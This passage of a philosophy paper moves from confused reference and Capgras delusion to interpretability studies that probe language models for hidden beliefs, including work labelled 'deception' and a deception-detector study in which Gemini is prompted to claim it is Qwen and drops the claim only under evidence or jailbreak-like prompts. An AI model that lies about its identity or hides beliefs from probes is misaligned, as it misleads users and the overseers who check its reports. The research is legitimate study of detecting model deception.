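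The rule makes "Charley is Ant A" indeterminate, but Frost-Arnold and Beebe think this sentence should be false. If it isn't, then by the same reasoning "Charley is Ant B" isn't false either, and the two together imply that Ant A is Ant B, which is false. A more elaborate version of the theory gets the desired answer by adding a rule that makes an identity sentence false whenever exactly one of its names is confused, but this addition looks ad hoc.

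### Camp's four answers

Camp thinks that Fred's sentences about Charley, even "Charley is an ant", are neither true nor false. According to the abstract of his *Précis of Confusion* (2007), they do not fit the world tightly enough for us to evaluate them that way. He also denies that Fred's mistake is a false belief about the ants. Camp holds that when we say Fred "thinks Ant A is Ant B", we are taking a position on how to judge Fred's reasoning, not describing his state of mind.

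MacFarlane's *The Logic of Confusion* sets out Camp's case against approaches like Field's. Camp thinks charity requires us to count Fred's arguments as good whenever we would accept arguments of the same form from someone who wasn't confused. He concludes that we should not assign truth values to Fred's sentences, because any of the usual ways of doing so would make some of these arguments invalid or weak.

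This charge seems to fit Fred's inductive arguments best. Suppose he has seen Charley choose grapes over raisins ten times, five times with each ant, and concludes that Charley prefers grapes. Whichever ant we take "Charley" to name, only five of his ten observations are of that ant, so his evidence is weaker than he thinks. But it isn't clear why charity should stop us from saying so. MacFarlane points out that we can call an argument bad without blaming the person who gave it, just as we don't blame a colour-blind man for his mismatched socks.

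Camp also objects that a standard of validity must be one the reasoner has cause to care about. Fred has no way to think about either ant separately, so Camp doubts that he would care about a standard that mentions two. MacFarlane replies that a confused reasoner surely has reason to care about whatever ants are really there, even if he can't tell them apart. But MacFarlane agrees that a defender of Field's method still has to explain why Fred should care about that particular test.

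Camp proposes to replace truth with expert advice. He imagines two authorities, Sam and Sal, who investigate the colony thoroughly. Let Sam take "Charley" to mean Ant A and Sal take it to mean Ant B. Each simple sentence gets one of four values:

- *Yes* if at least one of them says yes and neither says no.
- *No* if at least one of them says no and neither says yes.
- *Unknown* if neither has an answer.
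- *Yes and no* if they disagree.

An argument is valid if the conclusion has a yes whenever every premise has one, and lacks a no whenever every premise lacks one. Camp thinks Fred would care about this standard because he would want to preserve the experts' good advice.

Sam and Sal answer only simple sentences, so Camp adopts the logician Nuel Belnap's rule for compound ones. "P or Q" gets a yes if either half gets a yes, and a no only if both halves get a no. "P and Q" gets a yes only if both halves get a yes, and a no if either half gets a no.

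We can now compare Camp's method with Field's. Sam says yes to "Charley is in the left chamber" and Sal says no, and they give the opposite answers about the right chamber. Each half of "Charley is in the left chamber or Charley is in the right chamber" therefore gets both a yes and a no, and by Belnap's rule so does the whole sentence. Yet Sam and Sal would each say yes to the whole sentence if asked. MacFarlane finds the same fault with "and". Both experts would deny that Charley is in the left chamber and the right chamber, but Belnap's rule again gives "yes and no". MacFarlane considers this serious because Fred was supposed to care about the values as a summary of expert advice, and here the summary is wrong.

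An inference that most people use without hesitation is also invalid in Camp's logic. Suppose Fred reasons that Charley is in the left chamber or is an elephant, that Charley is not in the left chamber, and that Charley is therefore an elephant. Sam says yes to "Charley is in the left chamber", so the first premise gets a yes. Sal says no to it, so the second premise also gets a yes. The conclusion gets a yes from neither of them, so the argument is invalid. But this form of argument is valid in classical logic, and we would accept it from someone who wasn't confused, so by Camp's standard of charity we should accept it from Fred.

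The simplest repair would be to record which expert said what. Camp rejects this because he thinks the values must not contain separate information about the ants that Fred has confused. MacFarlane sees no good reason for this restriction, though he thinks the records would become unwieldy with more experts. He tentatively suggests instead that Fred's claims are true or false only from a perspective, one for each ant. An argument is then valid if it preserves truth from every perspective. Every classically valid inference is valid in this sense, including the one about the elephant, and "left or right" is true from both perspectives. Unlike Field, MacFarlane does not go on to call the sentence simply true. He admits that he has not yet explained what it means to take up a perspective on Fred.

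Frost-Arnold and Beebe put the story to 214 students and analysed the answers of the 79 per cent who understood that there were two ants. Of these, 82 per cent said that "Charley is an ant" was true, and only 3 per cent agreed with Camp that it was neither true nor false. When told that only Ant A was eating, 33 per cent said that "Charley is eating now" was both true and false, 27 per cent didn't know, 21 per cent said it was true, and 19 per cent agreed with Field that it was neither. 63 per cent said that "Charley" refers to "only one of the large ants", but the researchers did not ask which one. The survey is better evidence that people reject Camp's view than that they accept any particular alternative.

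### The world as Fred takes it to be

Someone who wants to predict what Fred will do may find Field's verdicts unhelpful. If Fred sees a big ant in the left chamber, he will expect not to find one in the right, and will be astonished if he does. To explain this, we have to take into account that Fred thinks there is only one big ant, because the indeterminacy of his belief about the left chamber doesn't explain it on its own.

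Krista Lawlor objects that when Field's approach evaluates Fred's beliefs against two ants, we "give up on understanding" him and use him as an instrument for detecting facts, in a passage that Frost-Arnold quotes in *A new kind of semantics for confusion* (2011). According to the abstract on PhilPeople, her alternative is to treat confused names much like empty ones. "Santa Claus" stands for nobody, but we can still understand a child who believes that Santa Claus is coming and puts out a mince pie for him, by considering the world as the child takes it to be. Similarly, we can understand Fred by considering the world as he takes it to be, which contains a single big ant that eats grapes and raisins.

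Her objection seems right about explanation, but it is not a reason to give up Field's rule. We may want to know why Fred acts on his belief, but also whether it will mislead him. If he puts a grape in the left chamber for Charley, we can use what we know about the two real ants to work out that Ant A may get it and Ant B may go without.

Ruth Millikan describes a confused concept as an "amalgam" of distinct concepts. This fits the way Fred has combined his information about the two ants, but it is hard to say what such a concept would stand for. Frost-Arnold considers letting "Charley" stand for an object composed of both ants, but notes that Charley would then have twelve legs and two heads. Fred does not believe this about Charley. Two concepts can merge without becoming a concept of a merged object, so Millikan's description works better for how Fred's information is combined than for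 what his thought is about.

MacFarlane similarly says that Fred has one folder receiving information from two sources. This explains why Fred combines the grape with the raisin without asking whether the same ant ate both. Unnsteinsson argues in *Inference and identity* that some ordinary inferences cannot be explained this way and require a belief that the things in question are identical or distinct. The usual worry is that this starts a regress, because if Fred needs to believe that the grape-eater is the raisin-eater before he can combine his premises, he may need another belief to connect that belief with the premises, and so on. Unnsteinsson thinks this worry is too weak to defeat his argument. If he is right about Fred's case, Camp is wrong to say that calling Fred confused does not describe his mind.

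### One person taken for two

People also make the reverse mistake of taking one thing for two. Radulescu (2026) calls this *separatory confusion*, as opposed to Fred's *combinatory confusion*, and defends the intuitive view that it does not prevent the confused person from referring. Their thoughts still lead back to a single individual. Unnsteinsson holds that both errors can interfere with reference, but Radulescu concludes that Unnsteinsson's four arguments for this do not defeat the intuitive view.

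In *A Mental Files Approach to Delusional Misidentification*, Sam Wilkinson uses the mistakes of taking two people for one and one person for two to introduce the idea of a *mental file*, a store of information about a single individual. Suppose you start work at a research centre and think that one bearded man and two women with glasses work there. At a staff meeting you find that there are two bearded men, and that the two women are one woman who sometimes wears her hair up. Your file on the bearded man splits in two and your files on the women merge.

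Before the meeting, you might have believed that the woman with her hair up worked upstairs and that the woman with her hair down did not. These beliefs contradicted each other because they were about the same woman, but you couldn't have discovered this by reflection. Field's method isn't needed here, because each file has only one candidate referent, so one belief was simply true and the other false.

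On Wilkinson's account, we open a file when we first encounter someone, and that encounter determines whom the file is about even if most of what we later put into it is false. Learning that a man has red hair adds something to his file, whereas recognising him means retrieving that file and linking it to a temporary one for the man in front of us. A Capgras patient who looks at his wife fails to retrieve her file and opens a new one, even though he may remember everything about her and see her face perfectly well.

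The rule about first encounters is less convincing for Fred. In Camp's story he chose the name before he had seen either ant, so no encounter settled which ant it referred to. If he happened to see Ant A first and then saw Ant B every day for a year, it would be odd to say his file was still only about Ant A. Field's partial denotation seems to fit files that have drawn on two individuals for a long time better.

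Wilkinson contrasts his account with one on which we identify people by their properties, including how familiar they feel. That alternative works well for close relatives but less well for one patient who thought that almost everybody in a town had been replaced, since we don't expect acquaintances to feel very familiar. It also has trouble with Madame M., who believed that her husband's doubles had doubles of their own, because she should not have expected an impostor to feel familiar. Wilkinson suggests that such patients keep opening new files when they should retrieve old ones. In the Fregoli delusion, the patient instead retrieves a familiar person's file when he sees a stranger, which would explain why he names a specific person and doesn't just feel that he has met the stranger somewhere.

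Wilkinson allows that defenders of the rival view can reply that everyone we know may produce some emotional response, and that an impostor may become familiar after a while and then lose that familiarity. He also admits that there are not literally files in the head, and that talk of them partly redescribes the delusion. Like talk of fragments, it would explain more if it predicted something new. For example, if a patient's wife tells him about her new job while he takes her for an impostor, we should expect him to remember the job as the impostor's and not as his wife's.

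Wilkinson also considers whether files could explain why the delusion resists argument. When relatives protest that the man looks exactly like the patient's father, the patient already accepts this. If he never based his judgement on how the man looks, he won't change it because of how the man looks. But MF gave up his delusion because of his wife's ring, so evidence about a person's properties can sometimes correct the mistake, even if such evidence didn't cause it.

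### What the impostor is supposed to be

If Wilkinson and Radulescu are both right, the Capgras patient's belief is about his wife. His old file is about her, and so is the new one, because she is the person he opened it for. When he says "That woman is not my wife", he is denying that one woman is herself. But as Tumulty suspects, he may have no settled belief about what she is instead.

In *What is Capgras delusion*, Max Coltheart and Martin Davies note that researchers sometimes define the delusion as the belief that strangers have replaced close relatives, but that people form similar beliefs about an acquaintance, a familiar voice, a pet or a possession. In all five cases the patient believes that something unfamiliar has replaced something familiar, and Coltheart and Davies propose to count them all as subtypes of Capgras. They suggest that a weak bodily response to the familiar thing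 prompts the idea in each case. For the rarer subtypes this is a prediction, which researchers could test by measuring, for example, a patient's response to her own dog.

The rarer subtypes exist. *Canine Capgras* (Wright, Mindham and Burn, 1994) reports the cases of two women who each believed that an identical double had replaced her pet dog. *Capgras delusion for animals and inanimate objects in Parkinson’s Disease* describes another case and notes that such reports are rare.

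These cases suggest that the idea of an impostor is not essential to the delusion, since a replacement teapot doesn't pretend to be the original. The subtypes share something closer to the thought "this is not the one I know, but another in its place". That is enough to define a Capgras belief, but individual patients may believe much more, as DS did when he suggested that his father had hired the man who looked after him. We have to ask each patient what else they believe.

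Field's method can help when nothing settles exactly what someone believes. Suppose that everything a patient says and does fits three contents equally well: that the woman is some other woman, that she is a stranger, and that she is a hired double. "He believes that she is not his wife" is true under all three, but "He believes that somebody hired her" is true under only one, so it is indeterminate. We can therefore say that he definitely believes she is not his wife, even if the details of his belief are indeterminate.

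Conflict between internal states is harder to treat in this way. Fred's states all indicate that there is one big ant, and the indeterminacy comes from the colony. When the office door's face recogniser indicates Ann and its voice recogniser indicates someone else, "Ann" has only one candidate, but it is unclear which state, if either, counts as the door's answer. We could treat the possible descriptions of the door as the candidates, as McCarthy's rule does. "It takes the visitor for Ann or it takes her for someone else" would then be true even though neither half was true. But this would only record the conflict. To learn whether one state should prevail, we would still have to look at how the states are connected and what they control.

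The method also depends on having the right candidates. Fred's "Charley" has two because he has used the name for both ants in the same way, which is a reason to think that no fact favours either. But if we list believing and imagining as the candidates for a Capgras patient's attitude only because we don't know enough about how he would behave, the apparent indeterminacy may just be our ignorance.

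## Language models whose answers and internal states disagree

We can judge whether a Capgras patient has a settled belief about his wife only from what he says, what he does and a few measurements of his skin. Researchers who study a language model with public weights can record every number inside it while it answers a question, change any of them and ask again. So if a model accepts a false sentence while something inside it marks the sentence as false, they have a good chance of learning why. The model might have one belief that it does not express, two states that conflict, or a single state and a badly placed threshold for turning that state into an answer.

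### How a probe for truth works

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. A series of layers adjusts these lists and passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model uses the final list for the last token to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The numbers at each layer are called its activations.

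To train a probe for truth, researchers collect sentences they know are true or false, run each one through the model and record the activations at one layer. They then fit a simple classifier that takes only these activations as input. The usual classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the sentence is true. Suppose there were just two activations and the probe had learned the weights 2 and −1. A sentence with activations of 1.5 and 0.5 would get a total of 2.5, which converts to a probability of about 0.92. One with activations of 0.2 and 1.4 would get a total of −1, which converts to about 0.27.

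The researchers test the probe on sentences not used to train it. They often report the *AUC*, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true sentence higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can calculate it without choosing a cutoff between true and false.

A probe may score highly because it has found something that merely correlates with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that in any usable set of sentences, the true ones will also tend to be easy to verify online and widely believed. They had earlier tested probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell designed, which were trained on sentences without negations. The probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per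 cent once the set included sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France". A probe that had learned only to associate "Paris", "capital" and "France" would fail in this way.

A probe can track truth perfectly even if the model doesn't use what the probe reads. In the example with two activations, suppose that the second number tracks truth but the next layer multiplies it by zero. The probe could then sort every sentence correctly, but the number would have no effect on the model's answers. To find out whether the model uses a state, researchers have to change the state and see whether the model's output changes. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes such an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues. They trained a network on the board game Othello and found that a probe could tell from the network's activations whether a square held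 a black or a white piece. When they changed the pattern for a black piece to the pattern for a white one, the network chose moves that suited a white piece.

### Confabulation, deception and heterogeneity

By 2023, researchers had found that probes were often slightly better than models' own answers at telling true from false, and some compared this to lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested this comparison on the now very old models GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In one example, a model was asked "Is Sting a police officer?" and gave "yes" a high probability, while a probe favoured "no".

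They distinguish three reasons for such a mismatch. In *confabulation*, the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, while the probe has low confidence. In what they call "deception", both have high confidence but only the probe is right, though they do not claim that the model intends to mislead. In *heterogeneity*, the probe is more accurate on some questions and the model's answers are more accurate on others.

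The probe's advantage varied a great deal. For GPT-J, it was less than one percentage point on general yes-or-no questions (62.5 against 61.8 per cent) and 4.5 points on science exam questions (88.6 against 84.1). On a collection of true and false claims, the probe scored 71.0 per cent and the model 50.4. Only this last set contained many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors on it. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt for each set and thought a better one might change the result. If true and false claims were equally common, a model would also score about 50 per cent by giving the same answer every time.

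Most mismatches occurred when the probe or the model was unsure. The probes were better calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they gave to answers more closely matched how often those answers were right. But the probes had learned from many labelled examples, whereas the models had answered without any. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on labelled questions, its answers scored 6.9 points higher than the probe's on the science questions and 4.0 higher on the claims, but 1.7 lower on the yes-or-no questions.

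Confabulation gives us no reason to attribute a hidden belief, because the probe finds only uncertainty behind the confident answer. "Deception" fits a hidden belief best, but two conflicting states would produce the same pattern. Heterogeneity looks more like fragmentation, with some information available to the probe and other information available to the answer. Liu and colleagues used both sources by taking a weighted average of the two probabilities. Suppose the probe gives the correct answer a probability of 0.45 on one question and 0.9 on another, while the model gives it 0.95 and 0.4. Each gets one question wrong, but a simple average of 0.70 and 0.65 gets both right. With weights chosen on separate questions, averaging raised GPT-J's score on the science questions to 90.5 per cent. The average does the same job as the combining unit in the office door, but the researchers added it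 from outside, so it does not show that the model had one answer all along.

### A model that always answers yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, some premises and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. The conclusion was valid in half of the 1,200 trials, and in the rest a single change, such as a negation, made it invalid. The model answered "yes" every time. Yet an internal probe trained on 29 patterns of argument and tested on a thirtieth separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964.

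After finding this apparent hidden belief, the researchers examined a step between the activations and the answer. Before a model produces a word, it gives every possible word a score. The researchers subtracted the score for "no" from the score for "yes" to get a margin. The margins were generally higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.887. But all 1,200 margins were above zero, so the model would answer "yes" every time if it had to choose between the two words. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

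Villuri and colleagues found a better threshold at about 2.93. If a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.4 and an invalid one a margin of 2.5, the model answers "yes" to both, but the new threshold separates them. It raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent on patterns of argument that the researchers had not used to choose it. They did equally well without any labelled examples by setting the threshold at the median margin, since they knew that half the conclusions were valid.

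They also found the following results for larger models of the same family, which have 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (AUC) | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Margin (AUC) | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Correct with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The largest model did worse at answering than the middle one for a different reason: 113 of its answers contained neither "yes" nor "no". The probe had almost no advantage over the margin in both larger models.

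A badly placed threshold therefore explains most of the disagreement. The small model resembles the office door with a cautious owner, where one estimate controlled the lock, except that the owner's threshold was unusually high and the model's is so low that everything passes. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as changing the threshold. The examples moved the average margin to zero and raised accuracy to about 82 per cent, while largely preserving the order of the margins. A dispositionalist could compare this to the gunman leaving Joe, because the examples changed the model's circumstances and not its weights. They might also have taught the model something about the task, but it ranked most of the conclusions in much the same order without them.

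It is less clear what the model's internal state represents. A probe that read activations produced by the conclusion alone still reached 0.817, so part of the signal must reflect how plausible a conclusion sounds. But when the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one with their roles swapped, such a probe reached only 0.592, compared with 0.915 for a probe whose activations came from the premises as well. The model also had trouble when the researchers negated the question, so that "yes" became the right answer for invalid conclusions. It seldom answered "no", but 32 of the 40 times it did were for invalid conclusions. Perhaps the margin roughly reflected whether the conclusion was good, and the model did not adjust it to the question.

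In another version of the task, the 4-billion-parameter model had to answer with the letters A and B. With the options in one order, its margin had an AUC of 0.03, meaning that it ranked nearly every invalid conclusion above nearly every valid one, so no threshold could have helped. Villuri and colleagues think that the verdict was intact but attached to the wrong letter. Similarly, if a voter mixed up the columns of a ballot paper, we would not infer that he had changed his mind about the candidates.

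The researchers checked that their method could return a null result. They described a series of moves on a grid and asked the small model whether a stated position was the right endpoint. For four to six moves, the probe scored 0.581 and the margin 0.538, so there was little sign of an internal verdict that the answer could fail to reflect. For two or three moves, the probe scored 0.704 and the margin 0.587, which is consistent with an internal state that the answer does not fully reflect.

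### Common misconceptions

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide an example of a conflict that a new threshold could not remove. They studied 11 models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and recorded each model's activations after a correct or an incorrect answer. They found that they hardly needed a trained probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, because they could average the activations for each kind and see which average a new answer's activations were closer to.

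On four of the models, they compared probes with methods that use only the model's output. One such method uses the probability the model gives to an answer being true, and another measures how much its answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. The probes had AUCs between 0.80 and 0.94, and the output methods between 0.44 and 0.64. But on three ordinary sets of questions about science, common sense and facts, asking Qwen2-7B for its own verdict scored 0.93 to 0.95, about as well as comparing its activations with the two averages.

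The AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so a score near 0.5 means the model's own ratings hardly separate correct answers from misconceptions. The small model in Villuri's experiment ranked the conclusions well but put the cut-off in the wrong place. Here the ranking is poor, although the activations contain the information needed for a better one.

Cho and colleagues say that when a model confidently asserts a misconception, its output reflects what it believes, whether or not the belief is correct. If so, the model believes the misconception, and the probe has found something other than a hidden belief that it is false. Similarly, someone who believes that we use only a tenth of our brains may remember that people often dispute this. A scanner might detect that memory, but this wouldn't show that the person secretly disbelieves the claim.

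To test whether the internal state affects the model's answers, Cho and colleagues pushed Qwen2-7B's activations along the direction the probe had learned while the model was writing them. The strongest push towards correctness lowered the error rate from 56 to 52 per cent, and the strongest push the other way raised it to 61 per cent. A push in a random direction changed it by less than one percentage point, so the answers depend slightly on the learned direction. In a further test, removing the direction reduced the detection of correct answers to chance. This shows that the detector depends on the direction, but it doesn't show whether the model does.

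Two conflicting states explain the result better than a bad threshold does. The case for one hidden belief is weaker, because such a belief should affect what the model writes more than it does. The comparison with the model's output also used answers that the researchers supplied, so it does not show the model's internal state when it makes its own mistakes.

### Errors that stated confidence misses

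Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted mistakes in multi-step arithmetic problems. Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 6 pens and sells 20 pens, and the model has to say how many are left. Its context might contain the wrong starting total, 73 pens instead of 72. A model that relies on this earlier step will answer 53 instead of 52.

Researchers tested four models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. In all five versions, a probe detected whether an earlier step contained a mistake, with an AUC of at least 0.98. Probes trained on four kinds of mistake also detected a fifth, with AUCs above 0.91, so they were not relying only on features specific to the kinds they were trained on. Signals from the output, such as how evenly the model spread its probabilities over the next word, never exceeded an AUC of 0.70. When required to give a confidence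 rating, the models gave ratings at the two extremes and were wrong about equally often at both. Without extended reasoning, none of the four models expressed doubt in words in any of its 258 answers.

The probe was no better than chance (0.47 to 0.53) at predicting which planted mistakes would turn a correct final answer into a wrong one. This part of the evidence is less secure, because there may have been few changed answers to predict. The models solved only 23 to 31 per cent of the problems without a planted mistake, and the mistakes lowered this by just 4 to 8 points. The probe might also have given almost every faulty problem the same high score, in which case its scores could hardly distinguish them.

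A new threshold for the confidence ratings would not help, because high and low ratings went with the same rate of error. A student who is told to continue from a given number may do so even if she has noticed that it is wrong, and we would excuse her as we excused Joe. The model does not seem to be doing the same with the 73. If it believed the number was wrong and did not say so, telling it to recheck its work should have improved its answers, but Goel and colleagues found no clear gain. When they instead had the model redo the faulty step, the probe signalled an error on only 32 to 39 per cent of the problems, down from at least 96 per cent, but accuracy did not improve either. They conclude that the information is present and do not claim that it affects the answer.

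A state that registers a mistake without affecting what the model says or does next is a poor candidate for a belief. It is more like a prosopagnosia patient's skin response to his wife's face when he still takes her for a stranger. The result is better evidence that the model has two disconnected states, only one of which controls its answer, than that it has a hidden belief.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

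Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for treating an internal state of a language model as a belief. Each condition can be met to varying degrees.

*Accuracy* requires the state to be mostly right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs. The reason for this requirement is that beliefs are supposed to help explain why models do so well. *Coherence* requires the state to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" 0.8 and "Proust was French" 0.9, it should give their conjunction between 0.7 and 0.8, and "Paris is not in France" 0.2. *Uniformity* requires the same state, read in the same way, to work for different subjects. A direction that means "true" for geography and "false" for medicine fails this requirement. *Use* requires the state to guide what the model does.

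The state that Cho and colleagues found seems to meet the first of these conditions, accuracy, easily. But TruthfulQA is an odd test of accuracy, because a model may well have false beliefs about its questions. If a model really believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a probe for its *beliefs* should classify that claim as one it accepts, and a probe that marks every misconception as false would be wrong about that model's beliefs. The similar results on ordinary questions are better evidence of accuracy in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense, though the researchers had to fit the method separately to each set of questions.

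The evidence for coherence is mixed. The probe still worked on new wordings of the answers, with an AUC of 0.926, but Cho and colleagues did not study negation, on which the earlier probes had failed.

Uniformity is the hardest condition for this state to meet. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on the three ordinary sets of questions. They scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on another set, although a probe trained on that set reached 0.99. Probes trained on several sets at once averaged between 0.73 and 0.91 on unseen sets in five larger models, but stayed close to chance in the small GPT-2 models. So the larger models may have a state that indicates truth across subjects, but it is not the direction found by training on TruthfulQA alone.

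The steering experiment provides some evidence that the state is used, since pushing the activations from one extreme to the other changed the error rate by 9 points. Overall, the state is somewhat belief-like in the larger models and much less so in the small ones.

Herrmann and Levinstein value coherence partly because it lets us understand a model as seeing the world in roughly one way. This aim is reasonable, but it makes their conditions a poor tool for deciding whether a system has two conflicting beliefs. Each of Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street was accurate enough to get him around Princeton and guided what he did, but together they were incoherent. If we treated incoherence as evidence against belief, we would have to say that he believed less than he thought he did. An advocate of fragmentation would prefer to test each fragment for coherence separately.

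### Keeping a log of a network's attitudes

Herrmann and Levinstein say what a belief-like state should do, while Chalmers sets out a programme, which he calls *propositional interpretability*, for finding all of a network's attitudes and their contents. He argues that this requires identifying propositions as well as active concepts, because a network in which "kill" and "humans" are active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. It also requires identifying the network's attitude to each proposition, because a network could represent a war as something that has happened, as a goal, or as a supposition to reason from.

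The aim is *thought logging*, in which a system would take facts about a network's structure, weights, activations and relevant surroundings, and produce a list of the network's attitudes over time. In Chalmers's example, the log of a chess-playing system lists the goal of winning, then a judgement, with a confidence of 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. A complete log would be infinitely long if anyone who believes p also believes "p or q" for every q, so the system might record only active judgements or the most important attitudes.

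Chalmers takes the idea from David Lewis's problem of radical interpretation. Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out from those facts what he believes, wants and means. Researchers have nearly that much knowledge of a network, though nobody has it of a person.

Researchers would still need a theory of which attitudes go with which physical or computational facts. Chalmers says that most such theories rely on two principles. According to the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with in the right conditions. According to the use principle, what a state represents depends on what it leads the system to do. Probes depend on the information principle, and interventions depend on the use principle.

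Chalmers illustrates the second with work by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who found activations in GPT-J that were important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers can retrain that part of the network so that the model says "Rome" instead, and it then also advises people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it does not answer "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who really believed that the tower was in Rome could complete both sentences. Chalmers concludes that the method has not found a robust representation of the proposition.

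The two principles can disagree, and then it is unclear what to record in the log. In the arithmetic experiment, the activations carried information that an earlier step was wrong, but the model hardly used it. Confidence is also hard to determine for the small model that always answered "yes". We can use its margins to rank the conclusions it favours, but we can't read its confidence from a margin of 3.4, because the natural threshold of zero was useless. We could convert the margins into probabilities by checking how often conclusions with each margin are valid. Those probabilities would measure how confident *we* should be after seeing the margin, which may not be how confident the model is.

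Chalmers does not claim that anyone has a complete theory yet, and he expects the work to take decades. He suggests replacing "belief" with more precise terms if networks turn out to have states that the word describes poorly. Researchers could then describe the model in the arithmetic experiment accurately without first deciding whether it believes that 73 is wrong. This would leave open whether such a model has beliefs in the ordinary sense.

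### Beliefs that match no single state

A more basic worry is that a belief may not correspond to any particular internal state. Researchers have found such a state for refusal in some models. It is a direction in the activations that reliably makes the model refuse a request, so we can check whether the model is about to refuse by reading one variable. But a model could store a fact in several slightly different ways and use a different one for each phrasing of a question. A belief could also depend on many simpler states, or on how the whole network works together.

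For example, suppose a chess program that searches through possible moves is choosing between two. After the first, the opponent's replies lead to positions that the program values at 3 and −2. After the second, they lead to positions that it values at 1 and 0. The program scores each move by the worst position that the opponent's reply can lead to, so the first move is worth −2 and the second 0, and it chooses the second. Before the search, nothing in the program stores the information that the second move is better, although the program will reliably act on it.

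Gilbert Ryle made a similar point about minds in *The Concept of Mind*. He imagined a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is. The university is the way these places are organised, so the visitor is wrong to look for another building. Looking for the one state that is a network's belief might be the same kind of mistake. Ramsey and colleagues thought that if human memory had no separate state for each belief, there would be no beliefs. Ryle's comparison allows the milder conclusion that a belief belongs to the system as a whole.

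Chalmers can accept much of this. His logging system receives facts about the whole network, so it could list a belief without locating it. He treats a record of the mechanism behind each attitude as optional. For the chess program, the system could record a disposition to prefer the second move before the search, then a judgement that this move is better once the search has produced the values −2 and 0. Even if a belief involves half the network, finding out which half would be informative.

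These replies support the goal more than they support the present methods. A probe trained on one layer works only if the belief leaves a readable trace there. Success with a fact such as the Eiffel Tower's location does not show that "this safeguard is adequate" will leave such a trace, since a model may have to work that out from many considerations. If some beliefs belong to the whole system, a probe result that contradicts the model's answer shows that one part disagrees with what the whole system does. We would need a further argument to conclude that the part reveals what the model really believes.

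### Whether content depends on the world outside

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, raise a different difficulty for reading beliefs from activations alone. They imagine that a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a network named SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. She asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's weights and calculations, but these don't explain this. The programmers had trained the network on millions of old cases until its outputs came close to the scores that human assessors had given. With different training data, the same initial program might have ended up predicting people's favourite films.

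Cappelen and Dever are *externalists* about such systems: they explain what a system's states are about partly by facts outside it. They start from the idea that SmartCredit's outputs are about credit risk because of their causal history. Suppose a hospital trained a network on medical records and, by coincidence, ended up with exactly the same weights as SmartCredit's. Given the same list of numbers, both networks would do the same calculations and produce 550, so no probe could tell them apart, but one result would be about a loan and the other about a patient.

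Chalmers's programme allows for this because the logging system also receives relevant facts about the network's surroundings. People who train probes supply such facts themselves when they label sentences as true or false. This is a good reply to the claim that externalism makes the programme impossible. It also means that a log of a network's beliefs would have to draw on the history of its training as well as what researchers find inside it.

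That history may not settle what a state represents. SmartCredit learned to match the assessors' scores, which usually followed the real risk but were sometimes wrong. So 550 might represent how risky Lucie is or what an assessor would have said about her, just as the frog's state might represent flies or small dark things. Similarly, a language model first learns to predict what people write, so a state that a probe identifies with truth might instead represent what people would accept. Misconceptions help distinguish these possibilities because many people accept them even though they are false. The probes on TruthfulQA followed the truth where many people would not, which counts against the state representing what people would accept. But their designers had trained them to do that, so the result shows what someone can extract from the activations, not what any state has the function of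 representing.

Externalism can also imply that two states that seem to conflict do not, because they represent different things. An ant's path record and its view of the skyline contradict each other only if both represent the position of the nest. Suppose that one state of a language model represents whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, while the state behind its answer represents what a typical person would write next. The first could mark the claim as false and the second could still lead the model to write "Sydney", and both could be accurate. The model would then be like a quiz show contestant who has to guess the most popular answer in a survey and says "Sydney" although she knows that the capital is Canberra.

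## Language models whose apparent beliefs change with prompt or training

When new instructions change a language model's answers, the model may have kept its old belief, as the quiz show contestant did, or acquired a new one. Further training raises the same problem, because it can change a model's answers without clearly changing its beliefs.

### Gemini told that it is Qwen

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe an attempt to make Google's model Gemini lie about its identity. They gave it a system prompt (text a developer places before a conversation) saying that it was Qwen, another developer's model. Gemini normally identifies itself as Gemini, so a claim to be Qwen seemed easy to recognise as a lie.

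The researchers then found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. It did so only when they presented convincing evidence that it could not be Qwen, or used contrived prompts like those people use to bypass a model's safety training.

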